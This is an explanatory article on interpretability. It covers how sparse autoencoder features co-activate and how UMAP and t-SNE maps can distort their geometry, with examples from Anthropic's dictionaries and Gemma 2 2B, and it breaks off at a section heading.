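# What Co-activation and Low-Dimensional Maps of Sparse Autoencoder Features Reveal About a Model's Concepts

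## Sparse autoencoders and the kinds of geometry measured on them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one. A language model turns each word it reads into a long list of numbers. The autoencoder rewrites that list as a sum of a few parts, which it picks from a learned set of thousands or even millions, often called a dictionary. Many of the parts match something a person can name, such as words beginning with "w", flattery, or security holes in code.

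Researchers have studied which sparse autoencoder features fire on the same text, which point in similar directions, and how the whole set looks when projected into two dimensions. They have reported neighbourhoods of related features, a region for code and mathematics, and circles on which the weekdays and months sit in calendar order. Researchers still dispute where these patterns come from. A circle of months could be part of the model's computation, a reflection of how people write about months, or an artefact of the autoencoder or the projection method.

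### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers for each token, where d ranges from several hundred in small models to many thousands in large ones. These vectors are the model's raw activations.

Researchers usually interpret activations using the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and its strength to the distance along that direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gave the idea its current popularity. Under this hypothesis, if concept i has strength zᵢ in some text and direction aᵢ, the activation is the sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … over all concepts. The best-known evidence is older and comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus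 "woman" lands near "queen". This arithmetic was less reliable than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of such analogies on one test but under 30 per cent on a larger one.

Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that refer to the linear representation hypothesis by name, 447 of them from 2025 alone, and found that the papers do not all make the same claim. On a strong reading, every concept a model uses has its own direction, though the circles of weekdays are evidence against this. On a weak reading, some concepts do, which almost no result could refute. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats it as a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues propose tying each claim to a particular model, layer, concept and body of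 text. Results from a model trained on the board game Othello show why the choice of concept matters. A linear readout distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while another distinguished "my" pieces from "yours" with 99 per cent accuracy.

The survey also distinguishes whether someone can read a concept out of the activations from whether the model uses that information to produce its output. For example, someone could find the weekdays arranged in a circle in the activations even if the model doesn't use that circle.

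A model needs far more concepts than it has dimensions. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, but a great many more can be nearly so. The standard measure here is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard bound for random directions of a simple kind, in which the chance that a given pair has a cosine beyond ±μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). With d = 2,000 and μ = 0.2, that chance is less than one in 10¹⁷. A dictionary of 16,000 random directions has about 128 million pairs, so we would expect none of them to have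 a cosine beyond ±0.2. Random directions are the simplest null model for feature geometry, and real dictionaries do not match it.

In superposition, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. This causes interference, since reading out one concept also picks up a little of every other concept present. Superposition still works because any given text contains few of the possible concepts. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m concepts are present at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout to recover each of them approximately. For a fixed k, the number of concepts a layer can hold therefore grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

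A corollary of their proof is that near-perpendicular directions are sufficient for linear readouts to recover the concepts, but not necessary. The readout for "cat" must be nearly perpendicular to the direction for "happy", but the directions for "cat" and "happy" can overlap. An extreme construction adds the same long vector to every concept's direction. If that vector is three times as long as the part that differs, any two directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and linear readouts still recover every concept, though this takes more dimensions. The overlap goes away if directions and readouts must all have length close to one. A high cosine may therefore mean that two concepts are related, or only that everything in the layer shares a component.

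### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Nobody hands the researcher a list of the model's concepts, so the autoencoder has to find directions from the activations alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, set out the standard version. Writing E for the encoder's matrix, D for the decoder's, and b and c for constant offsets:

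z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder takes an activation x and computes a score for every entry in the dictionary. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, leaving z, a long vector that is mostly zeros. The decoder then multiplies each score by that entry's own direction, a column of D, and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. An SAE feature is one dictionary entry, consisting of a decoder direction and its strength on a particular input. Many papers call it a latent.

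Training adjusts both matrices to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a constant λ times the sum of the feature strengths, which favors using few features. With a larger λ, the autoencoder uses fewer features but reconstructs less accurately. This penalty also shrinks the strengths of the features that do fire, so Gao and colleagues dropped it. Their TopK version keeps the k highest scores for each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone.

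The number of active features per token, written as L0, measures how long the description of one token is. When L0 gets close to d, reconstruction becomes trivial, since almost any set of that many directions is enough. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, of which 41 fired on an average token. Dictionary size is a separate choice. The largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained, on GPT-4, had 16 million features, and 7 per cent of them never fired in practice.

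The loss has no term that rewards a feature for being intelligible, sets the angle between two decoder directions, or rewards features for firing together. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with a direction for every possible activation could reconstruct everything perfectly using one feature per token, yet be of no interest. Whatever geometry a dictionary has is a by-product of fitting activations under a sparsity constraint.

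### What the toy models led people to expect

A theory of how the directions should be arranged existed before anyone had trained large dictionaries. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data whose concepts they had defined themselves. Each input was a list of numbers, one per concept, and each number was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it, again with a ReLU at the end. When most concepts were usually present, the network kept only the most important ones, as many as the narrower layer had dimensions. When concepts were rare, it represented more of them than it had dimensions, using directions that were not all perpendicular.

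The angles were regular. To describe them, the study assigns each concept a fraction of a dimension, which is the squared length of its direction divided by the sum of every direction's squared overlap with it, including its own. Three unit directions at 120 degrees in a plane each have a cosine of −½ with the other two, so each concept gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds of a dimension. In a network with 400 equally important, independent concepts and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at a few such values. Each concept gets one half in an opposite pair, two thirds in a triangle, three quarters in a tetrahedron, and two fifths in a pentagon. Interference acts like repulsion between charges on a sphere, and the arrangements resemble the known solutions to that problem.

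Two-dimensional maps of sparse autoencoder dictionaries, which researchers have drawn since 2023, show structure that the usual picture of superposition does not predict. In that picture, unrelated, rarely present concepts spread out as far as they can, as nearly perpendicular directions or as the corners of regular shapes, so a map of them should have no structure. In 2024, Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* illustrated the problem with a thought experiment in which someone knows what every feature means and when it fires, but places the directions at random. Under the superposition account, nothing important is missing, at least once the correlations between features are right. Yet a random placement would lose the circle on which the weekdays lie in order.

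Elhage and colleagues (2022) had also tested concepts that tend to occur together. Their toy networks gave such concepts perpendicular directions when there was room, placed them side by side when there was less, and merged two correlated concepts into one direction when there was less still. The researchers also warned that the polytopes seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be specific to the toy model. Clusters of related concepts are therefore somewhat less surprising than they looked, but calendar order is harder to explain from that work. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that order also follows from correlation once the toy data have the statistics of real text, because overlap between "December" and "Christmas" then helps reconstruction, while overlap between unrelated words would hurt it.

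### Angles, co-activation and shape

"Feature geometry" covers at least three different objects, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the others.

One kind of geometry is the set of angles between decoder directions. These angles are popular because they take little compute: a researcher can calculate them from the dictionary's weights without running any text. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high cosine means two features add similar vectors to the reconstruction, but does not show whether they are active on the same tokens. Most published maps show this geometry flattened to two dimensions by t-SNE or UMAP, methods that try to keep near neighbours near.

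Features co-activate when they fire on the same token or passage. Co-activation depends on the input text and the encoder, not on the decoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a feature in a TopK dictionary can have a decoder direction that closely matches a concept but an encoder activation that is almost never among the top k, so the feature rarely fires.

The activations themselves also form a cloud of points, one per token, which has its own shape. Researchers study either the raw cloud or one rebuilt from some of the features. For example, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped features by decoder direction, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting clouds.

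The angle between two features' directions is logically independent of how often the features fire together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that neither constrains the other, even if the dictionary reconstructs perfectly. For example, features for "Wednesday" and "Thursday" could have similar directions but might never fire on the same token, because no single token is both words. Conversely, two features with perpendicular directions could fire on exactly the same tokens. In practice, Li and colleagues found that features with similar directions also tend to co-activate more than random pairs, clearly in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and less clearly in its first layer. This is an empirical finding about a particular model and dictionary, and it could have come out otherwise.

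Principal component analysis (PCA) is the tool for describing the shape of a cloud of points. It moves the cloud's centre to zero, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to that, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. If the activations for the twelve months lie on a flat circle in 2,000 dimensions, the first two components will recover the circle and account for nearly all the variance. If the first two components account for only a tenth of the variance, a plot of them leaves out most of the variation. A component with large variance may also be uninteresting. When Li and colleagues took differences between pairs of related words in Gemma's first layer, the leading component mostly tracked the difference in word length.

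PCA also shows how the three objects are related. With perfect reconstruction, the covariance of the activations is D·Cov(z)·Dᵀ, where Cov(z) describes how the feature strengths vary together. The shape of the cloud therefore depends on both the angles between decoder directions and the co-activation of features. PCA on the decoder directions alone leaves out Cov(z), so it gives a feature that fires once in a million tokens the same weight as one that fires constantly. The spectra of decoder directions and raw activations should therefore differ, and Li and colleagues found that the variance fell off much more steeply from one component to the next for decoder directions.

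### Measuring co-activation

Counting how often two features fire together is easy. Turning the count into a score takes a choice, and some of the choices are bad. Take N passages, and let n₁₁ be the number in which both features fire, n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers in which only one of them does, and n₀₀ the number in which neither does. Let A and B be the total number of passages in which each feature fires. Then:

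simple matching = (n₁₁ + n₀₀) / N

Jaccard similarity = n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁)

phi coefficient = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(A(N − A)·B(N − B))

pointwise mutual information = log₂(N·n₁₁ / (A·B))

Simple matching is the share of passages on which the two features are both active or both inactive. Jaccard similarity ignores the passages where both are inactive. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to on-off values, and it is zero when the features are independent. Pointwise mutual information compares the observed number of joint firings with the number expected by chance, on a log scale where each additional bit means the ratio of observed to expected doubles.

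Suppose two features each fire in 100 of 10,000 passages and fire together in 50. Then n₁₁, n₁₀ and n₀₁ are all 50, and n₀₀ is 9,850. Phi is (492,500 − 2,500)/990,000, or about 0.49. Jaccard similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. By chance, the features would be expected to fire together in one passage, so their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Simple matching is 9,900/10,000, or 0.99. In the table, each feature still fires in 100 passages and only the overlap changes.

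| Passages with both | Simple matching | Jaccard | Phi | Pointwise mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.01 | minus infinity |
| 1 (chance level) | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 5.6 bits |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.6 bits |

The simple matching score barely changes. Two features that never fire together still score 0.98, because neither fires in 9,800 passages and each of those passages counts as agreement. Almost every SAE feature fires rarely, so almost every pair gets a similar score, and the remaining differences mostly reflect how often each feature fires.

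The other measures also have weaknesses. Jaccard similarity is misleadingly high for common features. Two features that fire independently in 9,000 of the 10,000 passages each will coincide in about 8,100 and score 0.82, although phi is zero. Pointwise mutual information is unreliable for rare features. A pair that fires once each, in the same passage, scores 13.3 bits, twice as much as the pair that coincided 100 times out of 100. Unequal frequencies lower phi. If a "Wednesday" feature fires 100 times, always in passages where a broader "weekday" feature fires, and the broader one fires 1,000 times, phi is only 0.30. The overlap coefficient, n₁₁ divided by the smaller of A and B, is 1 in this case, so it is better for finding a narrow concept inside a broad one.

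The size of the passage matters as much as the formula. Li and colleagues counted two features as co-active if both fired with a strength above 1 anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Features for "Wednesday" and "Thursday" will often fire in the same block even if they never fire on the same token, so groups built this way will tend to reflect topics and kinds of document.

### Where a pattern can come from

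If a map shows the month features in a ring, the ring may come from the projection, the dictionary, the text or the model. Each possible source requires a different check.

The projection is the easiest source of a pattern to rule out. Researchers can put random directions through the same procedure and see whether rings or clusters appear there too. They can also measure the pattern in the full space, since a ring that appears only after projection is an artifact of the projection.

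To check whether a shape depends on the dictionary, one can train another dictionary with a different random start, size or design, and also look for the shape in the raw activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) states its finding in its title. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every SAE design assumes something about how concepts are arranged, and may miss concepts that are arranged differently. The ordinary design assumes that concepts are directions, while some alternatives discussed in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) treat them as points. Even angles between plainly related features can depend on the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares two dictionaries for Google's Gemini, using 22 features for words that start with "a" or with particular pairs of letters, such as "ac".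 The median cosine between these features was 0.14 in the dictionary of 32,768 features. In the dictionary of 131,072 it was 0.008, about what one would expect of unrelated directions. Someone who had seen only the smaller dictionary would therefore have reported a similarity that is missing from the larger one, though size may not be the whole cause, because the larger dictionary also allowed twice as many active features per token.

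Researchers can test whether a pattern comes from the text by looking for it in word counts, without using a language model. Prieto and colleagues found a ring of months this way, using only a record of which words occur in the same stretch of Wikipedia text. A related control keeps the text but uses an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automatic interpretability tests as those from trained models. A dictionary full of nameable features is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the corresponding concepts, and a geometric pattern that also appears in a random network can't be something the model learned.

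Unlike a ring created by the projection, a ring present in the word counts may also be present in the model, since a language model learns from text, and the model may compute with it. Only an intervention can directly test whether it does, by changing the activation along the ring, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the output moves to the month or weekday that the new position represents. Engels and colleagues did this on simple calendar arithmetic, and the models' answers changed as predicted.

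## UMAP maps of features in Anthropic's dictionaries

In October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which includes maps of SAE features from a very small language model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. The researchers trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on the activity of those neurons and mapped three of them, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features. They used UMAP to place each feature as a point in a plane, based on its decoder direction, a vector of 512 numbers. One map shows the two smaller dictionaries, with 4,608 points in total, and another shows all three.

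Features that fire on similar text formed tight clumps. Features for Arabic script formed one, and features for base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, formed another. The smallest dictionary had one base64 feature, the next had three, and the largest had many more. Bricken and colleagues concluded that similar features have small angles between their directions.

This clumping did not fit the toy models of superposition, in which directions repel one another and spread out evenly. Bricken and colleagues suggested that related features clump because they fire together or, more importantly in their view, because they have similar effects on the model's output. For example, one base64 feature fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. They rarely fire at the same moment, but both raise the probability of nearly the same next tokens, so it makes sense for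 both to add nearly the same vector.

Pooling the dictionaries probably caused some of the clumping. All three reconstruct the same activations, so a concept they all capture should appear on the map at least three times, as features with nearly the same direction. The published clusters also depended on UMAP, because the team ran the clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, on a ten-dimensional UMAP layout rather than on the original directions.

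To control for the influence of the text, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the team could not make much sense of the rest. This control concerned what the features fire on, though, and a map of the shuffled model's features might still show clumps.

### The neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

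In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. Fewer than 300 features fired per token on average, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variance. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving around 12 million that did.

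The map is too large to inspect as a whole, so Templeton and colleagues explored the neighbourhoods of particular features, measuring closeness by the cosine similarity between decoder directions. The features closest to a Golden Gate Bridge feature were for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, including the Isle of Skye, were further still. The larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features in this neighbourhood that the smallest dictionary lacked.

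The plot around an immunology feature showed a cluster for weakened immune systems, which gradually gave way to specific diseases on one side and to antibodies and vaccines on the other. Features for legal and social immunity formed a separate cluster at the bottom. The neighbourhood of a feature for inner conflict had no clean clusters, but features for balancing trade-offs were close to those for opposing principles and far from those for guilt and reluctance. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the closer two features' decoder directions are, the more related their concepts tend to be.

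The Golden Gate result is based on cosine similarities in the full space, so the UMAP projection can't have created it. The description of the immunology neighbourhood relies more on the map, since it refers to the top and bottom of the plot and to one cluster's distance from the rest. Whether those positions mean anything depends on how UMAP works.

### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

UMAP follows the same general plan as t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008. Both algorithms turn distances between points into neighbour weights, then look for a two-dimensional layout that reproduces those weights.

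t-SNE begins with a point i and gives every other point j a weight that falls with the squared distance d²ᵢⱼ between them:

p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points other than i, so the weights add up to one. The scale σᵢ sets the size of i's neighbourhood. t-SNE chooses σᵢ separately for each point so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity, which the user sets. Points in crowded regions therefore get a smaller σᵢ than isolated points. The final weight of a pair, pᵢⱼ, is the sum of p(j|i) and p(i|j), divided by twice the number of points.

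The algorithm then gives each point a position y in the plane. The similarity qᵢⱼ of two points on the map is 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), divided by the total over all pairs. t-SNE moves the points around to reduce

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

A pair with a large p and a small q adds much more to this sum than a pair with a small p and a large q. Separating true neighbours therefore increases the sum much more than getting the distance between unrelated points wrong.

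McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, introduced a method that keeps only the k nearest neighbours of each point. Bricken and colleagues set k to 15. If ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, the weights are

v(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

with σᵢ chosen so that they add up to log₂ k, or about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. UMAP combines the two weights of a pair, v and v′, into v + v′ − vv′. During layout, neighbours attract each other in proportion to their weight. Each point also repels others, and UMAP saves time by computing this repulsion for a random sample of points, a technique that Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021), in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*, discuss under the name of negative sampling.

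Under these formulas, the nearest neighbour always has weight 1, however far away it is, so even a feature unrelated to anything else in the dictionary gets 15 neighbours and a strong pull towards the closest one. Another setting, the minimum distance, determines how tightly points can pack on the map. Bricken and colleagues set it to 0.05 for the smaller map and 0.01 for the larger one, so the tightness of the clumps depends partly on the values they chose.

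### What size, gaps and distance mean

The size of a cluster on a UMAP map is a poor guide to how varied its members are. UMAP scales distances separately for each point, so a dense group and a loose one can look equally compact. A cluster's area depends more on how many points it has.

Gaps on the map are also unreliable. A plane has much less room than a high-dimensional space. At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart, while 2,000 dimensions have room for 2,001. t-SNE handles this crowding with a similarity that falls off slowly with distance on the map, which lets points that are moderately far apart in the original space end up very far apart on the map. A wide gap may therefore correspond to a modest difference.

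Distances between clusters on a map may be meaningless. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, generated 5,000 points in ten clusters in ten dimensions, with the same distance between every pair of clusters. t-SNE drew some of the clusters in a ring around the others, so some pairs looked close and others far apart. A ring of clusters on a t-SNE plot is therefore weak evidence of a circle in the data. Starting the layout from PCA instead of random positions can help but does not remove the problem. Coda and colleagues also warn that t-SNE can form false clusters from weakly clustered data if the first phase of the layout runs too long.

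If a map doesn't show the expected groups, the problem may be in the weights between neighbouring points or in the layout. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) separates the two by measuring, before any layout, how much of each point's neighbour weight goes to points with the same label. No layout can recover groups that the weights don't reflect, but if the weights do reflect them and the map still doesn't show them, the problem is the layout.

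According to earlier theory, t-SNE shows sufficiently well-separated clusters in the data as separate clusters on the map. But inferring clusters in the data from clusters on the map is unreliable.

### Different data, same map

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that this opposite inference can fail badly. They measure clustering with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and a dataset's score is the average over its points. A score near 1 means tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means almost no separation.

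The central fact is that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's weights unchanged:

exp(−(d²ᵢⱼ + C) / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−(d²ᵢₖ + C) / 2σᵢ²)

= exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / [exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)]

= p(j|i)

The factor with C is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. This holds for any σᵢ, so t-SNE also chooses the same σᵢ. The layout step uses only the weights, so the two datasets have the same possible maps. Multiplying all the distances by a constant doesn't change the weights either, because σᵢ scales by the same factor.

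Adding a huge constant to all the squared distances in clustered data makes the differences between them tiny in proportion, so the points approach a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues use this to show that any dataset has an "impostor" with the same t-SNE maps and a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes. A map with a perfect score of 1 can therefore come from data with any score between 0 and 1. They built an impostor for a standard genetics dataset of 2,638 cells, and the two t-SNE plots were almost indistinguishable. The impostor kept the order of each cell's neighbours, but its differences in distance were far smaller.

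Conversely, nearly identical data can give completely different maps. Any two maps that t-SNE can produce can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. Datasets close to a simplex, meaning that their points are nearly equidistant, can produce every map that t-SNE can. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by no more than about 1 per cent and obtained strikingly different maps.

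A single added point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE separated the clusters, but they disappeared from the map when a "poison point" was added at the average position of the data. In so many dimensions, the centre is closer to most points than they are to each other, so the new point becomes almost every other point's nearest neighbour and takes much of the weight t-SNE assigns to neighbours. In a map of 2,225 BBC news articles, adding 220 poison points halved the silhouette score.

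t-SNE also hides outliers. Adding 1,100 outliers to the BBC articles left the topic clusters intact, because t-SNE absorbed the outliers into the existing map. Each point's weights on the other points add up to one, however far away it is, so even an outlier is pulled toward other points. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, no t-SNE map can separate one point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice, the separation rarely exceeded 0.2 times that width. PCA generally kept outliers visible.

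UMAP shares these failures to varying degrees. In experiments by Bergam and colleagues, the genetics data and their impostor gave similar UMAP pictures, although the clusters moved. UMAP was as unstable as t-SNE near the simplex. A single poison point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but several could change the shapes of the clusters considerably.

### Why decoder directions are a hard case

Bergam and colleagues did not study sparse autoencoders, but their results can be applied to decoder directions. The argument that follows is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result.

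The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos, where cos is their cosine similarity. It is 2.0 for unrelated features with a cosine of 0, and 1.4 for related features with a cosine of 0.3. Most pairs in a dictionary have a cosine near 0, so the decoder directions are nearly equidistant, like the vertices of a regular simplex, with related features slightly closer together.

Suppose every cosine in the dictionary were ten times smaller, so that 0.3 became 0.03. The squared distances would then be

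2 − 0.2cos = 0.1 × (2 − 2cos) + 1.8

which are the old ones multiplied by 0.1, plus 1.8. t-SNE ignores both changes, so its possible maps would be exactly the same. Yet a cosine of 0.03 is about what one would expect from unrelated directions in 2,000 dimensions.

UMAP behaves the same way if it measures distance as 1 − cos, as it did in the maps by Bricken and colleagues. That distance is half the squared straight-line distance between unit vectors. Adding a constant to every distance also adds it to ρᵢ, so the constant cancels in dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ, and σᵢ adjusts for any change of scale. With unsquared straight-line distances, the constant would not cancel exactly, which would explain why the clusters moved in the genetics example.

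The clumps on Anthropic's maps may still be real. An exact impostor needs about as many dimensions as it has points, so a dictionary of 20,992 directions in a 512-dimensional space cannot be one. All of these changes also preserve the order of neighbours, so a map can correctly show which features are closest to each other without showing how close they are.

Cosines between features are better evidence of similarity than a map is. The larger of the 2023 maps has about 220 million pairs of features, and by the standard bound for random directions, none would be expected to have a cosine beyond ±0.3 by chance. If the base64 features have cosines of 0.3 or more, the cosines alone show that their similarity is real.

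### Clustering without the map

Clustering the decoder directions in the full space is a more direct check. HDBSCAN finds regions where points are dense compared with their surroundings. It gradually raises the distance at which it links points and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of distances. It labels the remaining points as noise, whereas UMAP gives every point neighbours.

When researchers ran the clustering algorithm on public dictionaries for two small models, using cosine similarity, it left most features unclustered. In Gemma 2 2B, it labelled more than 90 per cent of the features in every layer as noise. In OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, it clustered about 35 per cent of the features in the best layer, and with some settings it labelled more than 90 per cent of those in the last layer as noise. UMAP plots of the clustered features showed clear islands, but the Gemma plots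 left out at least nine features in ten.

The clusters that HDBSCAN did find were often easy to name. One in the first layer of GPT-2 Small had 17 features, all for compass directions such as "northern" and "Western". Another, in layer 5, had five features for different uses of the word "side". The features in this second cluster share a word more than a meaning, so even a genuine cluster may not correspond to a single concept.

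The noise figures may mean that most features have no close relatives and that the neighbourhoods people describe are exceptions. Or HDBSCAN may be a poor tool for these features, since density hardly varies in a cloud close to a simplex. The settings clearly matter, and other clustering methods gave mixed results on the same features. Either way, the figures don't support the impression from a full UMAP map that nearly every feature belongs to some neighbourhood.

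Boundaries between groups of features also seem blurred in vision models. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, studied an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. Researchers had already catalogued its units for curves, lines and corners. An ordinary SAE showed meaningful structure within a family, such as the curve detectors, but the borders between families were fuzzy.

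Gorton's alternative, the group crosscoder, takes the activations for one image and learns to predict the activations for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of it. The resulting features formed much clearer families, but Gorton compared them on UMAP plots, not in the full space. Gorton also used plain cosine similarity for the ordinary SAE, but for the crosscoder counted two features as similar if any rotation or reflection made them match. This second measure is designed to bring together curve detectors that differ only in orientation, so it must account for some of the added clarity.

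Each crosscoder feature has a separate direction for every rotation, and Gorton also compared these directions by cosine similarity, without a map. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after half a turn, as expected from their shapes.

### Tools for exploring features

Specialists still disagree about how far to trust these maps. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich et al., 2025), a review whose authors include McInnes, one of UMAP's creators, describes a fragmented field with fundamental debates and no clear guidance for users. Several recent tools try to avoid the worst distortions.

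Coda and colleagues propose finding the clusters in the original space first, then drawing each one separately. Their method then moves, rotates or flips the finished drawings to make the distances between clusters as accurate as possible. A reader can tell which step produced which part of the picture, but a bad initial clustering will still distort the final result.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* introduces Concept Explorer, a system that lets users zoom from broad groups of features down to small neighbourhoods in SmolLM2, a small open model. The system organises features by their written explanations, so its neighbourhoods depend on how good those explanations are.

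*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second diagram beside the UMAP plot. The tool covers the chosen features with overlapping balls in the full-dimensional space, draws each ball as a dot, and connects two dots if their balls share a feature. Yan, Liu and colleagues applied it to dictionaries of about 65,000 features for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one example, three features for music albums fell into the same ball. Two of them were true nearest neighbours, but the UMAP plot distorted how close they were.

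The two diagrams also differed in larger structure. In the middle layers, features for everyday objects formed two big clusters on the UMAP plot but many smaller ones in the ball diagram. However, the ball diagram tool by default shrinks the balls until none holds more than five features. Smaller balls overlap less, which may itself split a large group into pieces.

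## Regions for code, mathematics and prose in Gemma 2's features

Anthropic's maps place features by direction, and readers then look for neighbourhoods. Li and colleagues instead first grouped features that fire in the same text, without using their directions, and then tested whether each group occupies its own part of the space.

The study used one of the dictionaries that Google released for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features for layer 12, near the middle of the model. The model processed 50,000 documents from The Pile, a public collection of prose, scientific papers and code. Each document supplied at most 1,024 tokens, cut into blocks of 256, so the co-activation counts come from up to 200,000 blocks.

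Li and colleagues used the counts to score each pair of features in five ways: simple matching, Jaccard similarity, the overlap coefficient, phi and the Dice coefficient. The Dice coefficient is 2n₁₁/(A + B), which equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity, so Dice and Jaccard rank pairs in the same order.

They then applied spectral clustering, which treats the features as a network in which each pair has a link as strong as its score, Sᵢⱼ. The method looks for a division into k groups that cuts as little link strength as possible without making any group tiny. If gᵢ is the total strength of feature i's links, the algorithm computes the matrix

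Mᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ / √(gᵢgⱼ)

and takes its k leading eigenvectors, which give each feature k coordinates. An ordinary clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorts the features into k groups using those coordinates. The researcher chooses k, and the method returns k groups even if the features form a continuum. The number of regions is therefore not a finding.

With k set to 2, the features split into roughly equal halves, one active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With k set to 3, the prose half mostly divided into a group for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and a group for long scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five measures. Li and colleagues called the groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

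Each group covers a coherent area on a t-SNE plot of the decoder directions. But t-SNE can distort the separation between groups, so the case for the regions depends on two tests that Li and colleagues ran in the full space.

### How closely the regions match the directions

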